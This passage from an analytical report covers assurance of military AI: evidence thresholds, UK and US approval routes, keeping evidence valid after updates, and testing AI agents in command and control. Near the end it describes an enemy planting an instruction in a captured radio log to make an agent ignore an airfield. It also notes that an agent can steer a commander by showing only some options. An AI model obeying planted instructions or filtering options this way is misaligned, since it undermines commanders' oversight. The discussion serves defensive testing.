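The evidence so far supports this division of labour. Conservative Bayesian inference has a clear meaning and a proof behind it, so it is reasonable to use it to plan the drone's trial and report the result, provided that the package shows several values of *t* and *c*. Scores for the whole tree don't yet have either advantage, but a team can still use them to decide what to check next. If raising confidence in the radar from 0.90 to 0.99 improves the top score more than any other change, the testers should probably check the radar first, but they should not treat a top score above 0.95 as a reason to field the drone.

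## Who reviews the package and decides whether to field the system

No score can determine whether to field the drone, so a person has to weigh the package and take responsibility for the decision. Developers, testers, lawyers and security staff produce the evidence. Assessors who had no part in producing it should then check whether it supports the claim. Finally, the risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk.

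Assessors should be separate from the risk owner as well as from the developers. Suppose the assessors conclude that the drone's trial was too short, while scouts are dying on patrols that the drone could fly. The risk owner may reasonably field it anyway. Someone doing both jobs would be tempted to write that the trial was long enough, and the next unit to receive the drone would believe it. If different people do them, the package can contain both the assessors' finding and the risk owner's reason for overriding it.

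### The British route under JSP 936

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. They cover nearly all defence projects that use AI, from weapons to personnel software, but not ordinary search engines or low-risk office tools. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, appears to be the latest. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is now due.

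Under JSP 936, risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate and keep doing so throughout the system's life. The directive requires only that confidence in a system be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and sets no scale for judging this. A drone that an operator watches constantly therefore needs less evidence than one that flies unattended. When the evidence leaves considerable uncertainty, the risk owner must understand that uncertainty and explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

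The more serious the risk, the more senior the approver. Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

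The ministry's five ethical principles include reliability, so a drone that crashes too often is an ethical risk as well as a safety risk. A project too cheap to reach a minister on cost alone can therefore reach one because of its ethical risk. Weapons and novel or contentious uses receive special attention, and teams must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk warrants a decision at the top of the department.

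The rating depends on the residual risk, assuming the safeguards are "working as intended". The planner alone would take the drone out of the safe corridor on 20 missions in 1,000, and the monitor is supposed to reduce this to 0.2. Someone who trusts the monitor might rate the risk as moderate and leave the decision to the Army, while someone who doubts it might choose "major" and send the drone to a defence-wide committee. Somebody therefore has to judge the evidence for the monitor before it is clear who has the authority to do so. Showing the rating both with and without the monitor would let a senior official see how much it depends on that one safeguard.

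#### Where ethics, safety and security evidence meet

JSP 936 leaves the ministry's existing safety and security rules in place and adds connections between them:

- The team's hazard analysis must cover both safety and security, and any new hazard that the AI introduces must go to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Security analysis must consider misleading inputs as well as ordinary intrusions, and the findings must go into the relevant safety cases.
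- The team must analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the AI. The same analysis supports the ethics review, the safety case and the legal review.
- The team must tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains.

A team that followed these rules would have a good chance of discovering the painted roof that makes a blocked landing spot look clear, because the security specialists would have to consider that possibility and the safety engineers would have to read the specialists' findings.

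Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures and that people know where to take a concern, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. The yearly statement is therefore evidence about the organisation's procedures, and a risk owner should not treat it as a technical endorsement of a particular drone.

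This limited role fits awkwardly with the directive's requirement that, when developers transfer a system to an operational command, the command's senior officer "understand and accept the risk of using the product". An officer without a technical role can do that only with help from people who have examined the evidence.

JSP 936 is also less firm about independent assessment than about paperwork. It requires separate data for verification, which a separate team uses to check the model. But it says only that large or ethically risky projects, and teams that produce AI regularly, "should" have an independent check on ethics. In the ministry's usage, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. A project could therefore comply with JSP 936 without any outsider examining its whole argument, although separate safety rules may require a review of part of it.

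### Difficulties in applying JSP 936

The ministry admitted from the start that its teams could not yet meet every requirement. The cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" in many ways, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply.

A year later, the Ministry of Defence still described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In their statements, the senior officers all named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the main problem. Their agreement is more convincing because the organisations were reporting on themselves and had reason to play down their difficulties.

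In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a study of the directive, JSP 936. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how evidence is managed, how people and AI interact, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. Their study can show where teams are likely to struggle, but it doesn't measure how many do, because they reviewed the directive's requirements rather than a sample of projects.

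JSP 936 does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two risk owners could follow it and still reach different decisions about the same package. Given 2,995 clean missions and a proof for the monitor, one might approve the drone while the other demands another thousand flights in gusty weather. A fixed threshold would make their decisions more consistent, but no single threshold could suit both a drone and a personnel database. Published examples of packages that risk owners had accepted or rejected would help more, because a new risk owner could compare the drone with a similar system.

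The law firm Burges Salmon regards the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for practitioners as an important sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and support their claims about it. But *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl, lists the toolkit for assessing ethical risk as unavailable to the general public and tells readers to ask their contacts in the ministry or Dstl. A small company bidding for its first defence contract may have nobody to ask, and may not know how the ministry will rate its product.

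The purchasing system is another problem because the UK has no separate route for buying software or AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. AI projects therefore follow procedures built on assumptions about hardware.

### The American route

The United States divides the work among more offices. For a typical programme, the main roles are:

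- **The programme manager** runs development, oversees the contractor and assembles most of the package.
- **The service's operational test agency** runs trials with typical users and evaluates the results. It belongs to the same service as the programme but does not answer to the programme manager.
- **The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation**, who heads DOT&E, oversees testing for major programmes and others that the office selects. The director approves their operational test plans and reports to the Secretary and to Congress.
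- **The milestone decision authority** decides whether the programme may move to the next stage. On the software route, this official is simply called the decision authority.

The test agency both produces evidence and assesses it. This is acceptable when it assesses the drone, because the agency did not build the drone and gains nothing if it passes. It is less satisfactory when the agency assesses its own trial. For example, if the range's radar loses drones near the ground, the people best placed to notice are the ones who chose the radar. DOT&E provides a second opinion on the programmes it oversees, but these may not include a small drone.

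The director also cannot veto a system. US law has long barred major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on it. If the report is unfavourable, the decision authority can still go ahead. The law mainly ensures that officials and Congress have the findings before that decision is made.

Safety risks go through a separate approval process. Under the Pentagon's engineering policy, a programme manager can accept a risk that MIL-STD-882E rates as low or medium. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high one goes to the service's head of acquisition. A user representative must also agree to any serious or high risk. As in the UK, a doubtful estimate can determine who reviews it. The estimate that a reconnaissance drone has a 0.05 per cent chance of ever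 killing someone made its risk "serious", so its programme manager could not accept it. If the team had judged the chance "improbable" instead of "remote", the risk would have been medium and the programme manager could have accepted it.

An armed version would also need the senior review of autonomous weapons, and any networked version needs a security authorisation. Several officials may each have accepted part of the risk before the package reaches the decision authority, yet the painted roof could still be missing from all their lists. The package should include a single list of accepted risks, naming who accepted each one, so that the decision authority can look for dangers that nobody has accepted.

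### Guidance for software programmes

The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, in place since 2020, lets programmes deliver software in frequent small releases. It is now the department's main route for buying custom software, and many AI programmes use it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether its rules and related guidance cover what a programme office should do about AI.

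They invented a programme for software that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and traced it through the documents and decisions the pathway requires during planning. They then did the same for a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans, to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the pathway. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave direct instructions, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

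The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting software, only testing received the top rating:

| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of data sources, label quality and dataset versions |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents, which a team may overlook |
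| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
| Life-cycle management | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining a model or authorising it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to check that people can supervise and override the system |

The weakness in traceability matters most to a reviewer. If the targeting software made a bad recommendation, its team might be unable to tell whether a software attack, poisoned training data or a compromised model caused it. A programme could also follow the pathway's rules and still produce a package without the records to show that the fielded model is the one testers examined.

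Lugo and Davis want the Pentagon to create a branch of the pathway for AI that specifies what these documents must contain. Each office could instead adapt the general rules, but an office that has never dealt with a model whose performance declines may not know what to ask for and may accept whatever its contractor proposes.

One analyst, who had worked in defence acquisition, assigned the ratings, and another might have drawn the line between "partial" and "explicit" elsewhere. The study covers planning, not what programmes do afterwards. Its list of governing documents, compiled in November 2025, omits the December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI. Including it would probably have strengthened the case for the "explicit" rating but would not have filled the gaps in human oversight or life-cycle management.

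### The dispute over speed

Adding required documents to the pathway would conflict with the Pentagon's current push for speed. In the January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the side that learns faster will win. Commercial models are improving so quickly that a system that waits two years for approval may be obsolete when troops receive it. The Department of War therefore wants operators to try AI early, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give users a first demonstration, and the CDAO was to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

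This effort includes the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements and which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to set up. The Under Secretary also receives monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects, so the official responsible for the board has a strong interest in keeping those projects on schedule. Hegseth's memorandum does not require the board to hear from testers before it grants a waiver, or to record what evidence the waiver removes. It calls for measurements of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but does not specifically require a count of failures.

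Delay can also kill people, so the case for speed is stronger than it may sound to a safety engineer. Suppose a unit loses one scout a month on patrols that the reconnaissance drone could fly instead. A trial of 2,995 missions takes about five months, so five scouts would die while the unit waited. Now suppose the unit fields the drone at once, and it turns out to have 10 dangerous failures per 1,000 missions, ten times the limit in the claim. It would crash about 30 times in those five months. If one crash in 1,000 kills somebody, the expected number of deaths is 0.03. The unit should clearly use the drone, and testers should collect data from its flights.

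The answer changes if the drone is armed. Suppose it mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for an armoured one, and comes across 300 civilian vehicles in the same five months. It would attack about three of them. If each carried two people, six civilians would die to save five soldiers. This comparison leaves aside whether anyone is entitled to trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives. A waiver that is sensible for the unarmed drone could be indefensible for the armed one, but the memorandum does not instruct the board to treat them differently.

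British leaders are also pressing for speed. In June 2026, the Defence Secretary and senior colleagues told defence personnel in a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, how important it was to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) respond in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that rapid investment may undermine the security it is meant to provide unless the government also invests in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency.

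One example is an American strike on a school during the war with Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people checking it missed the mistake. If these reports are correct, an algorithm with a higher accuracy score might not have prevented the strike, because the failures were in its data and in the human check. The case therefore supports reviewing the whole package more than it supports running more tests on the algorithm.

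The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity for independent review. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave DOT&E with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. He cited an internal review that had found redundant functions not required by law. Some of the office's work may well have duplicated that of the services' own test agencies, as a second opinion always does to some extent. With half the staff, the office has to oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, and the planned overhaul of test policy adds to its work.

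The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major programmes, but it can waive requirements that exist only in Pentagon manuals and instructions. These include most of the detailed rules on testing AI, such as the rule on the withheld test set. The Senate defence bill would turn some of the rules on autonomous weapons into law, which would stop the board from waiving them.

A waiver removes a requirement but adds no evidence. If the board waived the drone's operational trial, the test branch of the assurance argument would be unsupported, and the package should record this. The risk owner, knowing what had not been checked, could still field the drone, perhaps with a narrower claim or closer supervision.

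### The supply of independent assessors

Even an official who wants an independent assessment may struggle to find someone to do it. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied the problem with Imperial College London, using interviews and focus groups in defence, national security and policing. Its report, *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found obstacles to both supply and demand, including shortages of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure. These obstacles reinforce each other. An organisation without its own experts may not realise it needs an assessment or recognise a good one, which gives companies little reason to train more assessors.

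The problem extends beyond defence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), groups the difficulties facing outside assessors under quality, skills, access to information and innovation, and considers three possible ways to assure the quality of their work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade body techUK, reports that there is demand for assurance but that the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet exist. techUK represents companies that could sell such services, so it may overestimate demand, but it has less reason to exaggerate the lack of qualified people.

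The number of assessors needed depends mainly on how often they must repeat their work. Suppose a ministry has 100 AI systems and a full review of each takes 135 hours, the higher of the earlier estimates for scoring a large argument. Reviewing every system once a year would take 13,500 hours, or about eight full-time assessors working 1,600 hours each. If every system were updated monthly and each update needed a full review, the ministry would need about 100 assessors. Better records of what each update changed would reduce that number, because assessors could skip the parts of the argument that still held.

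Independence is also of little use without skill. Suppose a package has ten serious flaws. An engineer on the project can find eight of them but, under schedule pressure, reports only four. An outside assessor who knows little about drones finds three and reports them all, so the engineer still exposes more flaws. A ministry short of experts might therefore do better to have engineers assess drones from each other's projects than to hire a firm that has never worked on one.

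Outside assessors also need access. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a commentary on techUK's website, describes a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The US military faced losing a model that it used across its operations. Anthropic maintained that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the government disagreed, and according to the commentary neither side could point to an independent evaluation that both accepted. Such an evaluation might have established how often the model made mistakes in realistic missions, but the risk owner would still have had to decide how many mistakes were tolerable.

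## Keeping the package valid after fielding

An assurance package describes one version of a system under the conditions of its trials, but the system and the conditions it operates in start to change soon after fielding. Kapusta and colleagues therefore treat assurance as lasting only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and carries acceptable risks. A risk owner who approved the drone in March needs a way to tell in September whether the reasons for approving it still hold.

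### How evidence ages

What a team must redo depends on what has changed:

| Change | What usually survives | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers update a model | Evidence about parts that the update cannot affect, such as the motors | The model's test scores and model card, and tests of how it works with the rest of the drone |
| A sensor or data feed changes | Proofs and tests of parts that do not use it | Tests of every model that does use it, and the comparison between training data and real inputs |
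| The enemy adapts | Evidence about failures that need no enemy, such as a flat battery | The search for deceptive inputs, the security assessment, and the comparison between trial missions and real ones |
| The unit goes outside the defined use | Everything, but only for the original use | The claim, the hazard analysis, and tests in the new conditions |

Enemy adaptation is the hardest change to notice because it does not appear in the configuration records. If opposing troops start hiding vehicles under a new kind of netting, the vehicle-marking software might find 70 per cent of them instead of 95, even though every file still matches the one in the test report. Sensor changes can be almost as easy to miss. For example, a routine update that sharpens the camera's images does not change the model, but it gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data.

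### Maintaining assurance as a working procedure

The third phase of the Kapusta framework, "maintain assurance", deals with these changes under rules the team wrote before fielding. Its activities have no fixed order, since some run continuously, some at intervals and some only after a particular event.

Monitoring covers the model's performance, the operating conditions, the health of the system, signs of mishaps and data drift. Data drift means that the system's inputs no longer resemble those its developers used. Interrupted landings are a convenient sign of drift for the drone because anyone can count them without knowing whether the landing model was right. At the false-alarm rate found in testing, a unit flying 140 missions a week should have about nine interrupted landings. Twenty in one week would almost never happen by chance, so something about the images would probably have changed.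 The count would not reveal missed obstacles, because they raise no alarm.

The team also collects operators' complaints, maintenance records and reports of failures in other units, and tracks changes in the law. Someone has to review this information regularly, though the framework does not specify how often.

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a risk the team may not have anticipated. These triggers are too vague to act on, so the assurance plan should make them specific. The drone's plan might require reassessment after any dangerous failure, after 20 interrupted landings in a week, or before a move to a new region.

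The plan controls versions by stating what a change request must contain, who reviews it and how technicians verify which version each drone is running. Retraining counts as a change. If two drones in a unit run different versions and nobody notices, the unit's flight record mixes evidence about both.

The team updates the package after an incident. If a drone hits a mast that went up after the survey, the unit stops flying that route, and the team looks for the cause and warns other units. The team records the crash in the assurance case as a defeater of the claim about collisions. It should also add masts to the hazard log and to the tests that later versions must pass.

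### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, the test and evaluation master plan must include a monitoring plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. It must also list the measures that testers will need to check again as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The manual also requires the programme manager to set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

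Test organisations must make "timely detection of data drift" possible. They must also support monitoring and control of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts and ways to disengage it or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. As far as possible, they should automate regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

The manual does not define "timely". A week may be soon enough for software that sorts maintenance reports but too late for a weapon.

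Returning to an earlier version helps only if the update caused the problem. If the cause is a change in season or enemy tactics, the old version will probably do no better. Going back also reopens any security hole the update closed. The package should therefore list the earlier versions that are still fit for use, with the evidence for each.

### Service history

Once the drone is in service, every mission adds to its service history. This evidence is more realistic than trial evidence, because the crews are tired, the weather is uncontrolled and the enemy is real. It also costs little to collect, since the unit would fly the missions anyway.

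But crews may not report every failure, especially if they were breaking the rules at the time. A drone with 2 dangerous failures per 1,000 missions, twice the limit in the claim, would have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over 500 missions if crews reported every failure, and a 61 per cent chance if they reported only half. An operator who takes over a drifting drone and lands it by hand can also turn a near-failure into a recorded success.

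Also, no one chooses the conditions to match the claim, so a unit might fly 480 of its 500 missions on calm mornings. Automatic recorders help with both problems if they log wind, light, position and every manual takeover.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records that count a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. For the landing model, four errors in 50,000 decisions could mean four abandoned landings or four undetected obstacles.

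Ideally, the log would record each decision with its inputs, conditions and software version, so that someone could later work out what the right decision was. This is difficult after an intervention. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what the drone would otherwise have done, and their conclusion depends on the simulation.

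### Retraining the landing model after 500 missions

Suppose a unit flies 500 missions without a dangerous failure, and engineers then retrain the landing model on new pictures of obstacles. Nothing else changes. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that marks each part of an assurance case after a change as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". For the drone, the marks might be:

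| Part of the package | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's proof and the braking measurements | Reuse | The monitor does not use the landing model |
| Delay before braking starts | Recheck | A slower model on a shared processor could delay the monitor |
| Battery evidence | Recheck | More false alarms would mean more aborted landings, which drain the battery |
| Operators' training certificates | Recheck | Operators may have learned habits that suited the old model |
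| The landing model's test scores, data card and model card | Revise | They describe the old model |
| The claimed rate of dangerous failures | Revise | Every mission ends with a landing |

The second row shows why "nothing else changes" needs checking. At 10 metres per second, an extra delay of 0.3 seconds would add 3 metres to the drone's stopping distance.

Testers can also run the retrained model on images from the old flights, if the engineers did not train it on them. At 20 images per landing, 500 missions yield about 10,000 images, which is enough to measure false alarms well. But if the spot is blocked on 1 mission in 200, the images include only two or three blocked landings, far too few to measure how often the model misses an obstacle.

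#### An argument for reusing the missions

On their own, 500 missions without a dangerous failure support only the claim that the old version of the drone has fewer than about 6 dangerous failures per 1,000 missions. Applying this evidence to the retrained version requires an argument that retraining did not make the drone more dangerous.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that an assessor who uses the old version's record to argue that a new version is safe must be equally confident that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. If the assessor believes only that new versions tend to be better, a very long clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because an excellent old version is harder to match.

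Adding an independent safety monitor usually satisfies the stronger condition, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. Retraining is less predictable. If the old model found 90 of 100 blocked spots and the new model finds 95, the new model may still miss three that the old one caught. The team should examine those three before claiming that retraining did no harm.

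Let φ be the assessor's confidence that it did none. Then

confidence in the new version ≥ φ × confidence in the old version.

The right-hand side cannot exceed φ, however many clean missions the old version flew. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove that, until the new version has flown missions of its own, the confidence they can guarantee also tends to φ as the old version's record grows.

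Suppose the assessor was originally 90 per cent confident that the drone met the engineering goal of 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 missions. After 500 clean missions, confidence in the old version is at least 93 per cent. If φ is 98 per cent, the new version starts at about 92 per cent, and the assessor can put that figure into the conservative Bayesian formula in place of *t*:

| How the assessor treats the 500 missions | New clean missions needed for 95 per cent confidence |
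|---|---|
| Counts them as if nothing had changed | 330 |
| Reuses them with φ = 98 per cent | 629 |
| Reuses them with φ = 95 per cent | 980 |
| Discards them and starts again at 90 per cent | 830 |

By this method, reuse saves flights only if φ is above about 96 per cent. Below that, the assessor would do better to rely on the new version's own design evidence. Combining the two in one calculation could do better than either alone. A φ of 98 per cent is also hard to justify. It would mean, for example, that only one in 50 similar retrainings had made a drone more dangerous, and few programmes have retrained often enough to show this.

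*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that taking everything the assessor believes about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. A terrible old version would soon fail a new trial, but an improved version of it might be just good enough to pass and then fail later.

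Old evidence can lose much of its value even when only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, 1,000 clean driving scenarios from winter replace only about 120 in summer, using the same two thresholds as the drone example (1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000). They criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it all, but leave software changes to future work.

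### The 30-day target

The Department of War wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, but its January 2026 memorandum sets out no way of reassessing them in that time. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects that contract awards will depend more on how quickly suppliers update their models and that there will be less time for testing and authorisation. The manual's monitoring duties do not cover these models, because the manual excludes generative AI.

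In practice, approval has sometimes taken much longer. When the Pentagon announced its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT would soon join it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By June, OpenAI expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it launched on 31 August, after months of security testing. A supplier's first approval probably takes longer than an update to an approved product, so the delay does not show that the target is unattainable.

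Replacing a supplier is a bigger change than any update. In September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). After such a change, test scores and system cards for the old model provide almost no evidence about the new one. The buyer can keep the package's claim and any tests that it owns and can run again.

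For reassessment to keep pace with monthly releases, a package would need:

- a record of which model version, dataset and measurements each item of evidence depends on;
- a statement from the supplier of what changed;
- automated tests of the old and new versions, with pass marks set in advance;
- a reserve of unused test data;
- reviewers who are available at short notice for the claims that matter most;
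- an earlier version that is ready to use if the new one fails.

Testers can easily neglect to keep some data in reserve. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warns them that they will almost certainly divide their data wrongly the first time, and tells them to save some for later.

#### Continuously updated assurance cases

Researchers have proposed ways to automate much of this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process in which a change reopens the affected claims. Software can rerun lightweight checks, such as automated proofs, while people review complex or high-impact claims, and each updated part of the case gets a new version number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides a template for comparing each version's safety with the previous one's, using regression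 results, incident trends and alert thresholds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a way to adjust confidence in a claim from safety indicators while the system operates.

These methods could save reviewers much clerical work, but they are still immature. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, proposes that certifiers re-examine only the arguments that a change affects, and schedules a demonstration for 2027–2029. Fortiss develops such tools and has an interest in promoting them, which makes its cautious timetable more credible.

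The savings also depend on a change having limited effects. A new landing model leaves most of the drone's case intact, but a new version of a large language model could change any of its answers, so nearly every claim about its behaviour would need rechecking. The behaviour of an AI agent with a memory can change even without an update.

Monthly updates are also incompatible with the drone's claim unless the evidence that each one is harmless is very strong. Suppose the drone received a new model every month and flew 600 missions on each without a dangerous failure. With φ at 98 per cent for every update, guaranteed confidence would eventually cycle between about 95 per cent after each update and 97 per cent before the next. With φ at 95 per cent, it would cycle between 88 and 93 per cent and never reach 95 per cent.

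Congress may require suppliers to provide some of the necessary information. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. If a supplier released a new version every month, three could appear between certifications, so the seven-day reports would be more useful as triggers for reassessment.

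The Pentagon could also apply the 30-day target selectively, although the memorandum doesn't distinguish between uses. If a new model makes a mistake in a travel form, a clerk can correct it, so 30 days may be plenty. For a model that chooses a drone's route, the unit could keep flying the version that testers have already examined until the evidence for the new one is ready.

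## AI agents in command and control

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, keep a memory and take a series of steps towards a goal. If an officer asks a chatbot about enemy armour near a bridge, it answers with text. An agent chooses its own steps to find the answer. It might search last night's intelligence reports, request a drone image, run the vehicle-marking software on it, compare the result with its own notes from yesterday and draft options for the commander. A program called an orchestrator passes the request to the model, carries out the tool commands the model writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle. The orchestrator may also hand parts of the task to other agents, called subagents.

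Armed forces want agents mainly for command and control, the work of directing forces towards a mission. Much of this work is collecting reports, updating a shared picture of the battlefield and comparing plans. Agents can do some of it in seconds, and the American military theorist John Boyd argued that the side that observes, decides and acts faster gains an advantage.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced its main project of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk,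 a government technology news site, reports that the agents will also support operational planning and predictive targeting. The CDAO leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO, but the office's programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

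The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. An agent that doesn't make a decision can still influence it through the options it presents. If it finds ten workable options and shows the commander three, the commander will probably choose one of those.

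The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement does not describe the tests. DoD Manual 5000.101 does not describe tests for such agents either, because it excludes both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Agents like these run on large language models, which are generative and which developers often train partly by reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

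No public update appears to have filled this gap by early December 2026. General rules on operational testing still apply to Agent Network, but its testers have no equivalent of the manual's instructions on datasets, metrics and monitoring, and reviewers have no published standard for judging whether the testing was rigorous.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each kind of method, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

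| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | An agent combines its tools in new ways, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses its own sources while it works |
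| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed before fielding | New tools, databases and subagents can join later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour although the software version stays the same |
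| Stability | The system's objective does not change | An agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other text that they write on the spot, so testers cannot specify those inputs beforehand |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents are hard to predict, and may act faster than a person can follow |

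One of their examples shows why sorting actions into classes is difficult. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both actions reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only one. If the tester chose the maintenance unit, the test would not cover a mistake in the other move that could expose the whole attack.

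An agent's choice of sources creates a security problem as well as a testing problem. A language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction. An enemy could therefore tell the agent to ignore a certain airfield by planting a sentence in a captured radio log. The log would have the right format and pass an ordinary input check.

Repeating trials is also harder. An agent that makes the right choice 99 per cent of the time at each of 50 steps, and cannot recover from a mistake, would complete only about 60 per cent of its tasks. Memory further complicates the statistics, because an agent that remembers its first trial is not quite the same system in the second. Testers can erase the memory between trials, but then they would not be testing the agent as a headquarters would use it.

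An AI agent's change of priorities can look the same whether it is right or wrong. For example, the agent might issue the same order to move fuel from one brigade to another because new intelligence justifies the move or because the agent has misread the commander's intent.

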